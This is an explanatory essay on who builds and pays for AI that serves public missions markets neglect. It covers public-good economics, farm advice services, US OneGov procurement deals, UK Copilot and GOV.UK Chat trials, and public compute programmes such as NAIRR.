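# Who Builds AI for Missions That Markets Will Not Pay For

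## Why some useful AI has no paying customer

Public-mission AI is AI that serves a public purpose but whose users or beneficiaries cannot or will not pay its full cost. Examples include monsoon forecasts for farmers with two hectares of land, software that looks for drugs against diseases of the poor, and assistants that help families claim the state benefits they are entitled to. Each could be worth far more than it costs to make. But the companies that train AI models earn their money from subscriptions, usage fees and advertising, and a subsistence farmer brings in little of any of these. Governments, charities and researchers therefore disagree about who should build such systems and who should pay for them. Much of the disagreement comes from the different reasons that customers are missing, since a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

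Economists usually begin with the idea of a public good, which Paul Samuelson defined in 1954 as something that one person can use without leaving less for others (it is non-rival) and that is impractical or far too expensive to withhold from people who do not pay (it is non-excludable). Street lighting has both properties, while bread has neither. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Asian Development Bank, also describes mixed cases. A streaming service is a "club good" because it can lock out non-payers, although one viewer does not use up the film. A fishery is open to every boat, but each catch leaves fewer fish. Both properties come in degrees, and most AI falls somewhere between these four types.

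Weather forecasting is close to a pure example of useful AI with no paying customer. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), an Innovation Commission briefing from a group at the University of Chicago, explains why. Once somebody has paid to produce a forecast, one more farmer can use it at almost no cost, and farmers share forecasts with their neighbours. No single farmer will pay what the information is worth, so firms struggle to earn a living by selling forecasts to farmers. Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor*, call better long-range forecasts "a classic public good", with benefits that could in theory exceed those of perfect insurance.

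### An invented forecast

Suppose a forecasting model costs $10 million to build. Twenty million farmers would each gain $5 by sowing at a better time, for a total of $100 million. At a price of $0.20, only 5 percent of them subscribe, and the builder takes in $200,000.

A private builder would spend $10 million to earn $0.2 million, so it drops the plan. Raising the price would not help, because the one million subscribers would each have to pay $10 to cover the cost, twice what the forecast is worth to them. A public funder goes ahead because the same $10 million produces $100 million in gains. That funder should not charge the $0.20 to recover a little of the money. Unless subscribers share the forecast, the charge would shut out nineteen million farmers, who would lose $95 million in total so that the treasury could collect $0.2 million.

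The 5 percent figure is probably too pessimistic. According to the Innovation Commission's *Improved Weather and Seasonal Forecasts* (2023), 86.5 percent of Indian farmers accepted the offer of an improved forecast of the rains, and on average they valued it at $1.22. Twenty million farmers paying $1.22 would bring in $24.4 million, more than enough to cover the cost of development. But nobody can collect that money in practice, because a seller would have to find out what each farmer is willing to pay, bill them all, and stop subscribers from sharing the forecast with their villages.

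A public funder can keep paying for years for a forecast that nobody acts on, whereas a firm that overestimates the value of its forecast loses its own money and stops. The funder's decision depends entirely on the $5 figure, and because no price exists to check that figure, it has to be tested by experiment. The Innovation Commission cites randomised trials of real forecasts in which the estimated gain ranged from $5 to $141 per farmer.

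### Spillovers, poverty and public buyers

The people who benefit from a project are often not its users. Benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems, are a good example. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a demanding benchmark costs its makers a great deal, while much of the benefit goes to regulators who use it to judge safety, companies that rely on it when they buy, and the public. In the formal version of the argument, α is the share of a project's total value that the maker can capture. A private maker builds only if α times the value exceeds the cost, but the project is worthwhile for society whenever the value exceeds the cost. Any α below one therefore leaves some worthwhile projects unbuilt. In the farmer example, α is 0.002.

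Governments can also underinvest when some of the benefits go to other countries. Weather data from one country improves forecasts in others, so, as the Innovation Commission points out, each government invests less in observation than the data is worth to everybody.

Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Private or Public*, extend the reasoning to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A firm can keep people out of these systems with passwords and fees. In their economic model, the firm tightens access until the extra profit today equals what it loses in future users, technology and reputation. The firm ignores benefits to outsiders, so it restricts access more than a planner who counted everyone's welfare would. They also score real language models on a "public goods index", on which OpenAI's models fell from 0.86 for GPT-2 in 2019 to 0.37 for GPT-4 in 2023. The index provides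 weaker support than the theory because it weights its components equally and uses rough stand-ins such as download counts. It also doesn't show who would have paid for GPT-4 if OpenAI had been unable to charge for it.

Poverty can also leave useful AI without paying customers, even if sellers can exclude everyone who doesn't pay. What people will pay depends on how much money they have as well as how much they need a product, so a poor household may not buy something even if the $5 it would gain matters a great deal. The economist Michael Kremer said in an article by Clara Hudson that smallholders in India are among the poorest people in the world. Poverty can also reduce the benefit of AI advice, because farmers may be unable to afford to act on it. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI advice services in Kenya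 and the Indian state of Bihar that the Gates Foundation funded. Half of the farmers who had not acted on the advice blamed their finances or said they could not get the seed, fertiliser or other inputs.

That leaves the state as the customer, and governments have substantial purchasing power. Public procurement, the contracts by which governments buy goods and services, averages 13 percent of GDP in low- and middle-income countries, or roughly $5.4 trillion a year, according to the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*. AI-enabled products are still a small share of it. But a mission may have only one possible buyer. A firm that spends $10 million on an assistant for benefit claims can sell it to the ministry that runs the benefits and to hardly anyone else. Once the firm has spent the money, the ministry can hold out for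 a price that barely covers the running costs, and a firm that expects this will not build the assistant. Annual budgets also discourage development, since they favour services that exist now over a product that might exist in two years. Debt limits spending further, and the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* warns that many governments have little fiscal space for costly AI programmes.

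### Building once, running every day

The $10 million in the example buys a model once. Running it is another bill, and how fast that bill grows depends on the kind of service. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the usual accounting for compute, the processing power (mostly specialised chips) that AI models need:

lifetime compute = training cost + (serving cost per token × number of tokens produced)

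A token is a fragment of text, about as long as a short word. The formula matters in practice because extra training can produce a model that gives equally good answers more cheaply. The extra training pays for itself once the number of tokens produced exceeds the added training cost divided by the saving per token. In a hypothetical example, if an extra $1 million of training saves a tenth of a cent per answer, it pays for itself after a billion answers. Twenty million farmers who each ask ten questions a season would reach that total in five seasons. A pilot with 20,000 farmers would need 5,000 seasons, so it should use the model that is cheaper to train.

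Company accounts show that running models takes a larger share of compute spending when a company has more users. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. At Z.ai, a much smaller Chinese developer, the figures for the first half of that year were $183 million and $9 million. Running models therefore made up about 40 percent of compute spending at Anthropic and 5 percent at Z.ai. Spending has since grown sharply, and Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

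Running costs keep AI from being a pure public good. A million people can copy a model's trained parameters, its "weights", without leaving less for anyone else. But producing an answer occupies a chip that cannot serve anyone else at that moment, and the chip's owner can charge for its use. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such models "impure public goods" and compare them to a lighthouse funded by dues from shipowners. They also imagine a library whose books are still a public good, free to all, but whose catalogue has grown so vast that nobody can find anything without hiring a private guide.

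The Indian state of Odisha runs an advice service for farmers by recorded voice message. As it grew from 1.4 million farmers to 5 million, the Innovation Commission reports, the annual cost per farmer fell from $0.76 to under $0.20. The total annual cost therefore went from about $1.1 million to no more than $1 million, so nearly all of it was fixed. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person, so its cost grows with use. OpenAI puts the cost of Farmer.Chat, an advice service from the non-profit Digital Green, at $0.35 per farmer, against $35 for traditional visits by advisers. This is an early estimate from a company that sells the technology. If the $0.35 were a yearly charge, serving twenty million farmers would cost $7 million a year, and two years of running the service would cost more than the $10 million build.

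At a gain of $5 per farmer, the public funder should still fund the service. The best price for the forecast was zero, but here it is above zero because each answer uses up resources. The funder has to find the money every year, limit the number of questions, or charge a fee like the lighthouse dues.

### What somebody has to build

A language model needs several other systems around it to answer a farmer's phone call, as in one of the Kenyan services that Collis and colleagues describe. A bean grower in Embu County calls and asks in Swahili when to plant. One model turns her speech into text and another translates the text into English. The system recognises a question about beans that depends on the weather, and fetches a forecast. A language model looks up planting advice in a library of farm documents and writes a reply, which the system translates into Swahili and converts to speech.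 She hears the answer five to eight seconds after she asked.

The data behind that call came from dozens of manuals, soil maps and crop calendars (more than a hundred in some services), which staff had to find and check by hand. Several of the five teams did the same checking separately, as tends to happen when nobody pays for a shared good. Compute affected speed as well as cost. One team cut its average delay by a factor of 25, to just under ten seconds, by moving to servers inside the country and sending smaller audio files.

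The teams could take a language model off the shelf, but speech and translation were harder. In one case the system turned the Hindi for "mushroom" into "mosquitoes", which garbled the farmer's question. Speech and translation often worked too badly to use in Gikuyu and Bhojpuri, which many of the poorest farmers speak. Collis and colleagues suspect that private investors will neglect such languages, and knowledge of small farms generally, because their commercial value is low.

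Farmers also need a way to reach the service, which means phone lines for those with basic handsets, WhatsApp for the rest, and trusted local staff to introduce it. In a survey of more than 800 users, the services scored well above similar digital ones. However, 30 percent of those surveyed had some higher education, which is not typical of smallholders, and the effect on yields had not yet been measured.

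Funders forget upkeep most easily, even though advice and software both go out of date. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) follows llama.cpp, a free program that lets people run AI models on their own computers. Early investment kept its company, ggml.ai, going for a while but did not fund permanent maintenance, and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, eventually absorbed the company. This is only one case, but it is a telling one because a great many "free" models depend on llama.cpp.

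An open licence deals with only one of the five layers. Stinckwich and colleagues found that the need for data, computing power and skills keeps many openly licensed systems out of reach of the people they could help. The UN-backed alliance that certifies digital public goods has tentatively approved very few AI systems, even after it revised its standard for them in 2025. Where companies already give a capable model away, as several do with weather models, the only parts nobody pays for may be the data, the phone line or the maintenance. A funder can save a lot of money by covering only those parts.

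### Four questions and five answers

Any approach to public-mission AI has to settle who pays, who builds the system, who sets its behaviour and who is accountable for it. One body seldom does all four. In the invented forecast, a treasury might pay and a university might build the model, but somebody must still set its behaviour by deciding how much certainty to require before announcing the rains. Farmers lose growing days with a higher threshold and seed with a lower one. If the forecast is wrong, somebody must be able to explain and correct the error, and perhaps compensate for it. That gets harder as more models are involved. The answer to the bean grower passed through at least four, and a bad planting date could have come from any of them.

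There are five competing views on who should do the work. Some people want governments to buy the AI from frontier firms, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Others want public compute, which a government pays for and shares among researchers and public bodies. A third group would pair private firms with national laboratories, which have scientific data and large machines. The Public AI Network (2024) and Tan and colleagues favour models that public institutions pay for, direct and maintain themselves. Some funders would rather name a result and pay whoever delivers it, which economists call pull funding.

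## The case for buying from frontier firms

A government that buys access to an existing model pays only a small part of what the model cost to make. Other customers around the world share the rest of the developer's research and training costs, which at Anthropic run to billions of dollars a year. A ministry that rents the model by the token pays mainly for its own use and can start once it has signed a contract. If it trained its own model, it would pay the whole fixed cost to serve one group of users.

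*The government has no business in AI* (2026), a Washington Examiner article by Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues against a "public option" for AI. The commentator Ezra Klein had proposed that the US government develop a model to compete with private ones. Nighohossian replied that a public developer would have to bid for scarce chips and engineers against the richest companies in history. Legislators would fight over where the data centres went, and whoever held power could change which newspapers the model trusted. The state also has a poor record with software. The tax authority recently needed billions of dollars to update its systems, and the health insurance site Healthcare.gov failed at launch after years of preparation. "A government AI would be obsolete before it was finished," he wrote. In his view, agencies should use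 AI but not develop it, just as they should not build cellphones.

The argument from cost is stronger than the one from Healthcare.gov. Private contractors wrote most of that site, so its failure is at least as much a warning about how governments buy software as about how they build it. Private models are also exposed to political pressure, since a government can use its contracts to pressure a supplier.

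Smaller countries have even more reason to worry about cost. *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI. Here’s why*, from the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, argues that Australia "can't brute force its way to frontier AI capability" because the costs are prohibitive and the country has few natural advantages. The centre would rather Australia worked on how the United States shares its models with allies. Even this argument for buying starts from a case in which the seller's government, the Trump administration, had blocked foreign access to some advanced models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* similarly advises leaders to "resist the urge to own every model and data centre", secure access to the best ones, and build at home only where it matters most.

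Speed is a further worry. Lockwood (2024), who works on AI infrastructure, complains in *A critique of the call for public AI* that many policy papers on public AI rest on ideas six months out of date. AI changes a lot in six months, which is a short time for a government.

A ministry that only wants to answer questions about childcare may not need a frontier model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), an academic framework for governments, treats buying or building as a choice to make task by task, and notes that national strategies usually combine approaches. The choice for each task depends on how much the best commercial model adds. The UK has some evidence on this from GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that uses the government's published guidance to answer questions. In the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), lead product manager Sam Dub said the team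 tried a range of models, including open-source ones, and chose Anthropic's Claude because it gave the most accurate answers without too long a wait. Dub gave no scores for the other models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gap was large.

GOV.UK Chat is also the best example of a buyer that switched. According to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, it first ran on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude. The team reaches Claude through Bedrock, an Amazon cloud service, and designed the system to let it swap in newer models. But this was an easy case, because the government owns the guidance, the test questions and the safety filters, and the model only has to turn the guidance into answers. Moving thousands of officials off an assistant they use every day would be harder.

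### How the OneGov deals work

The largest experiment in buying is in the United States. Federal agencies used to negotiate separately and often paid different prices for the same software. Since April 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys common goods and services for agencies, has negotiated one price with each software maker for the whole government under a programme called OneGov.

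GSA's *OneGov IT* describes how a deal works. A company offers a discount, which GSA usually makes available through the Multiple Award Schedule, its standing catalogue of contracts. An agency then places its own order, often through a reseller, and must still follow the ordinary rules, including getting quotes and documenting its choice. The supplier must have a FedRAMP security authorisation for cloud services or be in the process of getting one.

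The first AI offers cost agencies almost nothing. ChatGPT was $1 per agency for a year, Gemini was $0.47 per agency, and Microsoft's Copilot assistant was free for the first year. The Claude price is less clear, because GSA (2025) announced it as $1 per agency but later listed it as $1 per user. An agency with 50,000 staff would pay $1 under the first price and $50,000 under the second, though either is far less than a commercial contract would cost.

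Those offers began to run out in autumn 2026, and the suppliers have taken different routes since.

| Product | Opening price | Terms that followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency, until 30 September 2026 | 50% off tokens from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency or per user, extended to the end of October 2026 | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Same price, extended to 15 November 2026 and then to 28 February 2027 |

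OpenAI's new terms, which GSA announced in September, have no platform fee and no minimum order, and they cover state, local and tribal governments as well as federal agencies. OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). Anthropic followed in October with a similar deal at a smaller discount, described in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). Google has kept its flat price, and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported the second extension in November. GSA now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI", and its price list, *Buy SI*, also has Grok at $0.42 and Perplexity at $0.25 per agency until March 2027.

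The change from a flat price to per-token pricing matters more than the size of the discount. Suppose an agency's staff use ChatGPT so much that their tokens would cost $2 million a year at list price. Under the first deal the agency paid $1. At half price it pays $1 million, and if use doubles, so does the bill. GSA announced a percentage discount from a list price that OpenAI sets, though it describes the new pricing as stable. Wilkinson cites warnings from the analyst firms Gartner and Forrester that token bills are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can run up much of the cost.

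GSA says OneGov saved about $1.68 billion by September 2026, of which about $1.4 billion came from AI. In Washington Technology's *GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov* (2026), a spokesperson explained the sum:

saving = (commercial list price − price paid) × quantity bought

Where GSA lacks data on transactions, it adds savings that the vendors report themselves.

The formula gives the true saving only if agencies would have bought the same quantity at the list price. Suppose an agency would have bought 1,000 licences at $15 a month, or $180 a year, but instead gets 10,000 for a dollar. The formula records a saving of nearly $1.8 million, but the agency has avoided only about $180,000 of spending. The other 9,000 licences may be useful, but the agency would not have paid $180 each for them. GSA counts 3.5 million federal employees as having access, which puts the AI savings at $400 per employee,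 but nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have had a paid licence.

Figures for the number of people reached need the same care. MeriTalk's *GSA's OneGov Initiative Saved $1.1B in First Year* reports nearly 3.4 million users across 70 government organisations. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), a GSA director says the technology is available to about that many people. OpenAI counts a little over one million government users of ChatGPT, including state and local staff.

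### Trials with British officials

A cheap licence is good value only if it changes the work, and the UK government has tested this more openly than most. Its trials used Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams.

The largest trial gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies for the last three months of 2024. In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. Users chose a range, from under five minutes to over an hour, and the analysts averaged the midpoints, counting anything above an hour as 60 minutes. The trial had no comparison group, and only 7,115 people answered the survey. If everyone who did not answer had saved nothing, the average would be about nine minutes. That assumption is too pessimistic, since around 80 percent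 of licence holders kept using the tool, but the true average could be well below 26 minutes.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system, designed a better test. DWP (2026) compared 1,716 staff who had Copilot with 2,535 who did not, choosing the second group at random from similar grades and business areas. It used regression to adjust for measured differences between the groups, including how keen people were on AI, and estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. However, staff got their licences by volunteering or being nominated by a colleague, so the users may have differed from the others in ways the survey did not capture. Staff also estimated all the times themselves, and nobody had measured how long the tasks took before the trial.

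The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is the most sceptical of the three, mostly because the evaluators were stricter about what counts as time saved. They gave out 1,000 licences, about 30 percent to staff chosen at random, and asked everyone to keep a diary for a week. If someone threw away what Copilot produced, or did a task only because Copilot made it possible, the evaluators counted the minutes as lost. Most kinds of task still showed a small saving, but scheduling and making images took longer than before. The evaluators found no evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement either. That group had only six people, and only 32 percent of participants returned a diary.

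The three results overlap, because both departments also took part in the cross-government trial. They also date from late 2024 and early 2025, and today's models are much better. A better model could save more time, but the Department for Business and Trade's doubt was about how people used the time they saved. The department left value for money, the number a buyer needs most, to a later evaluation.

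### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat serves the public directly, so it comes closer to public-mission AI than an office assistant does. The Government Digital Service ran two pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a phone app over four weeks. Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers, counting an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published guidance. Accuracy rose from 76 percent in the earliest test to 90 percent, which the team attributes to its own data scientists and to better models. The safety filters blocked all 508 attempts to trick the system into giving harmful or improper answers.

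The system also attempts only 88 percent of the questions that fall within its scope. If the 90 percent accuracy figure applies to the answers it gives, about 79 percent of in-scope questions get an accurate answer. The user ratings (73 percent found it useful and 64 percent were satisfied) appear to come from a survey with just 45 responses.

An outside test found errors that could cost people money. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British charity initiative, tried common tax questions on the chatbot and reported the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot correctly explained that £5,000 of bank interest is below the level at which someone has to register for a tax return. But it said that giving a house to a sister would create no capital gains tax, although the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. When the testers asked whether an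 imaginary pensioner with a £33,000 pension should pay back a winter heating payment, the answer opened with a firm "No", which would be wrong if other income took the total above £35,000. The group thought accuracy on tax was below 90 percent, though its sample was much smaller. The chatbot links to the official guidance, but the taxpayer is still responsible for getting the tax right.

The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat scored higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants. The advantage is therefore unlikely to come from the bought model alone. A public team selected the source material, wrote the tests and added the filters, which is evidence against the claim that public institutions cannot build software. A government that wants to copy the result needs a team like this as well as a contract with Anthropic.

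### Agreements that bind nobody

Alongside its ordinary purchases, Britain has signed broader agreements with AI companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's (DSIT's) *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) commits the two sides to look for uses of AI in public services, explore investment in data centres and share technical information about risks. It is voluntary and has no legal force. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) runs for 36 months and is more specific. British scientists will get priority access to research tools such as the weather model WeatherNext, and the company will seek to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. This agreement is not binding either, creates no financial commitments and gives the company no advantage in later competitions for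 contracts.

The UK signed a similar agreement with Anthropic in February 2025. A year later a member of parliament asked whether the three companies had agreed to any specific, measurable results. In his reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan named none. He instead cited work such as an assistant that Anthropic is developing for GOV.UK and fixes by OpenAI and Anthropic for dozens of security weaknesses that government researchers had found.

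Supporters can fairly answer that such agreements cost little and give British researchers early access. Critics see them as a sales channel. Tech Policy Press' *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* describes a push to embed dominant American firms in public institutions, and notes that Google Cloud had offered civil servants free training in the same month. Since the agreements don't require anyone to deliver anything, they are poor evidence that buying works, and the contracts and trials are better evidence.

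### Whom the products reach

AI office assistants help officials first, and in Britain most of the officials who got them did not work directly with the public. DWP left its Jobcentre staff out of the trial, so a benefit claimant would gain only if time saved at head office led to a better service.

GOV.UK Chat reaches citizens at any hour. In its first weeks, before any publicity, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Those users were a little over 1 percent of the app's 563,000 registered users. But people need a smartphone, the app and an online account to use the chatbot. The guidance remains open to anyone with a web browser, and the team plans to explore a web version of the chatbot. A reader asked for figures on people shut out of digital services, but the reply gave none. Someone who is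 offline could still benefit indirectly if enough other people stopped calling the government's helplines, which take more than 100,000 calls a day.

The chatbot also explains rules without looking at anyone's case. Some people in the pilots wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their records, and that may be the help a family needs most when it is unsure whether it qualifies for a benefit. The team is working on a way to hand users over to departmental staff.

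Languages are a harder problem, as the teams behind the farm advice services found with Gikuyu and Bhojpuri. A 50 percent discount does not help a farmer whose language the product cannot understand. The government could pay a company to add the language, but it would then be commissioning new work, which it would have to specify and test as the only customer. Google DeepMind may adapt Gemini to England's curriculum for free because it wants to win the large market of English schools, but Kenya's agriculture ministry has much less to offer a company in return for supporting Gikuyu.

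## The case for public computing power

A ministry can buy only the AI that companies have decided to sell. Supporters of public compute want more people to be able to decide what gets built. They propose that the state pay for chips, data and support staff and share them among universities, non-profits and public bodies, whose researchers would choose their own projects. A crop scientist could then train a model on sorghum diseases without having to persuade a company that it could make money selling to sorghum growers.

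One argument for public computing power is that universities produced many of the early breakthroughs in AI, but none can now afford to train a model as large as the leading companies' models. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* cites a Stanford University policy brief which warned that this gap could close off research questions with no ready commercial use. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, warned a House committee that "advanced AI research might only be done behind closed doors", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Another argument is that officials do not know in advance which projects will work, and hundreds of teams who know their own fields will try things that no procurement office would think to specify.

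Public compute, however, supplies only some of what a public service needs. More chips would have helped the farm advice teams in Kenya and Bihar with their speech models, but not with checking their data or measuring the effect on yields. Academic careers reward publishing, so a researcher who has published a good forecasting model has little reason to keep it running for twenty million farmers.

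### How NAIRR works

The main American test of the idea is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's academic research. A 2020 law set up a task force to design it, and the task force suggested starting with a pilot. Bates recounts in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* that President Biden ordered a pilot in October 2023 and NSF launched it in January 2024. The Trump administration has continued it.

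NAIRR pools machines and services provided by other organizations. The public part is mostly NSF-funded university supercomputers, plus some Department of Energy equipment. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five systems with modern Nvidia chips (the H100 or its close relatives), ranging from 80 chips at Purdue University to 608 in Texas. These five systems have 1,360 of the chips in total, and other machines have about 870 older A100s. The private part comes from 28 companies and non-profits. Microsoft and IBM offer cloud computing, OpenAI and Anthropic offer access to their models, and Hugging Face offers software. Nvidia promised $30 million worth of technology over two years, according to ExecutiveGov (2024). NSF has also chosen ten datasets for the pilot.

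A researcher applies with a proposal of up to three pages that must explain the goal, the team's experience and exactly how much computing the work needs. At least two reviewers read each proposal, and review rounds are held about once a month. A committee with a representative from every provider, including the companies, then matches successful projects to machines and may grant less computing than requested. Applicants get a decision within three months. Those who succeed spend one to three weeks getting set up and have a year to use their computing time. Smaller "start-up" requests, for testing a method on one machine, get an answer within two weeks.

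The reviewers check the arithmetic closely. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) present a request they rate as excellent. The team had found that one training run took about 500 hours on a single A100, and it planned 200 runs, for a total of 100,000 hours. It asked for half of those hours on Nvidia chips at Purdue. For the other half, it asked for 25,000 hours on Intel chips in San Diego, apparently counting each Intel chip as twice as fast. Michael and Middelkoop criticise another team's request for 18,000 hours on four-chip servers because its figures did not add up to the total.

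Successful teams must publish their results and make what they produce openly available where possible, so that the public can use what it paid for. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists state, local and tribal agencies as eligible, along with universities, non-profits and small firms with federal grants, so a county benefits office could apply. But everyone on the project must work through an organisation based in the United States, so a Kenyan team could not apply on its own.

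The government also influences what researchers choose to study. The call that Argonne describes, which opened in May 2024, named cancer treatment, farming, water, the power grid and climate among its priorities. The list Dahan and colleagues gave in January 2026 covers general aims such as scientific discovery, automation, open-source tools and training, but none of those fields. A team working on water supply can still apply, but it now has to present its project as a contribution to AI or to science in general.

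Brandi Geurkink, who runs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that researchers using public compute need protection from government interests as well as corporate ones. Her concern is worth taking seriously because, from April 2025, NSF cancelled many grants that the administration considered too focused on diversity. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* reports that some of them dealt with detecting deepfakes, which Bates had listed among the subjects of NAIRR projects. The cancelled awards were ordinary grants, not allocations of computing time, but NSF is in charge of both.

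The NAIRR pilot has grown steadily. NSF counted more than 150 awards in late 2024. By spring 2026, the pilot had supported over 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. NSF's announcement of 1 September 2026 reports more than 800 research projects, and Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. These figures count different things, and none measures how much computing each team received.

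### The $35 million and the missing law

The September announcement was about a new operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The new centre will build a single website for applicants, train and support users, coordinate the providers and gradually take over the pilot's work.

NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the document that invited bids for the centre, offers one award of "up to $35,000,000 for a period of up to 5 years". Bruch, writing for the winning centre, also gives $35 million over five years. Tech Brew was wrong to report that NSF planned to spend $35 million a year; the average is $7 million. None of the money can go on the computers that researchers use, because NSF's terms forbid the centre to buy or operate them. NSF will review the centre's performance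 after two years.

The money for machines comes from elsewhere in NSF, mainly the office that funds research computing. That office spent $249 million on all its programmes in fiscal 2025, excluding a large new Texas facility with a separate construction budget (NSF, 2026). Future funding is uncertain. The White House asked Congress to cut NSF by 54.7 percent in fiscal 2027, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) would still give AI $655 million, about a sixth of the agency's regular budget. Congress can ignore the request, but NAIRR has no law of its own to protect it.

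Congress had not made NAIRR permanent by September 2026. The CREATE AI Act, which would do so, passed the House Science Committee by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June, and LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) lists no action after that. Four senators, two from each party, had introduced their version in April (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans*, 2026). In September, the House recessed until after the midterm elections (McDaniel, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, 2026). If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

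Government Executive describes NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of NSF's infrastructure, while MeriTalk says it has no permanent status. Both descriptions are reasonable, because NSF can decide to keep a programme running and a later director can decide to stop it. Hardly anyone in Congress seems to oppose NAIRR itself, and the greater risk is that it gets tied to something more contentious. Obernolte is also working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a draft bill that would combine NAIRR with rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws.

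### Britain, Europe and California

Other governments have put more of their money directly into machines. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compares nine governments and describes NAIRR as "outsourced provision" because it relies on companies' contributions. The paper contrasts NAIRR with New York's Empire AI, where the state provides money and university scientists make the technical decisions.

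The UK's AI Research Resource is closest to NAIRR in purpose. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. The European Union's "AI factories" are supercomputing centres that offer computing and support to start-ups and small companies as well as scientists. Its "gigafactories" would be much larger sites, built with private investors to train very large models, so they are closer to industrial policy than to a research service. California's public cloud, CalCompute, is still a plan. A state law of September 2025 would set up a group to design it and report by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature provides money.

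| Programme | Size | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | 1,360 H100-class chips in shared university machines (January 2026) | Up to $35 million over five years for the operations centre; NSF funds machines separately |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 H100-class chips in Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Cambridge (2025) | £225 million for Bristol; about £1 billion promised for a twentyfold expansion by 2030 |
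| EU AI factories | 19 sites chosen by October 2025 | About €10 billion for 2021–2027, including supercomputers |
| EU gigafactories | Up to five sites of about 100,000 chips each, as planned in 2025 | A planned €20 billion fund, with private investors expected to add more |
| CalCompute | None yet | None in the 2025 law |

The British and European figures date from 2025, and both governments planned to expand quickly. The Bristol machine alone already had four times as many modern chips as NAIRR's five systems, though Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's. The comparison somewhat understates American capacity because it leaves out the much larger public computers at the national laboratories. NSF also expects more capacity from Horizon, a machine in Texas that was due to start in 2026 and should have 100 times the AI computing power of its predecessor, Frontera.

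### Against a frontier firm

xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, said in 2025 that its data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation. That is nearly 150 times as many as NAIRR's 1,360. If NAIRR had its five systems to itself for a year, it would get about 12 million chip-hours, which the Memphis site could supply in two and a half days. NAIRR does not have them to itself, because other NSF users share some of the machines, and the frontier firms have expanded a great deal since 2025.

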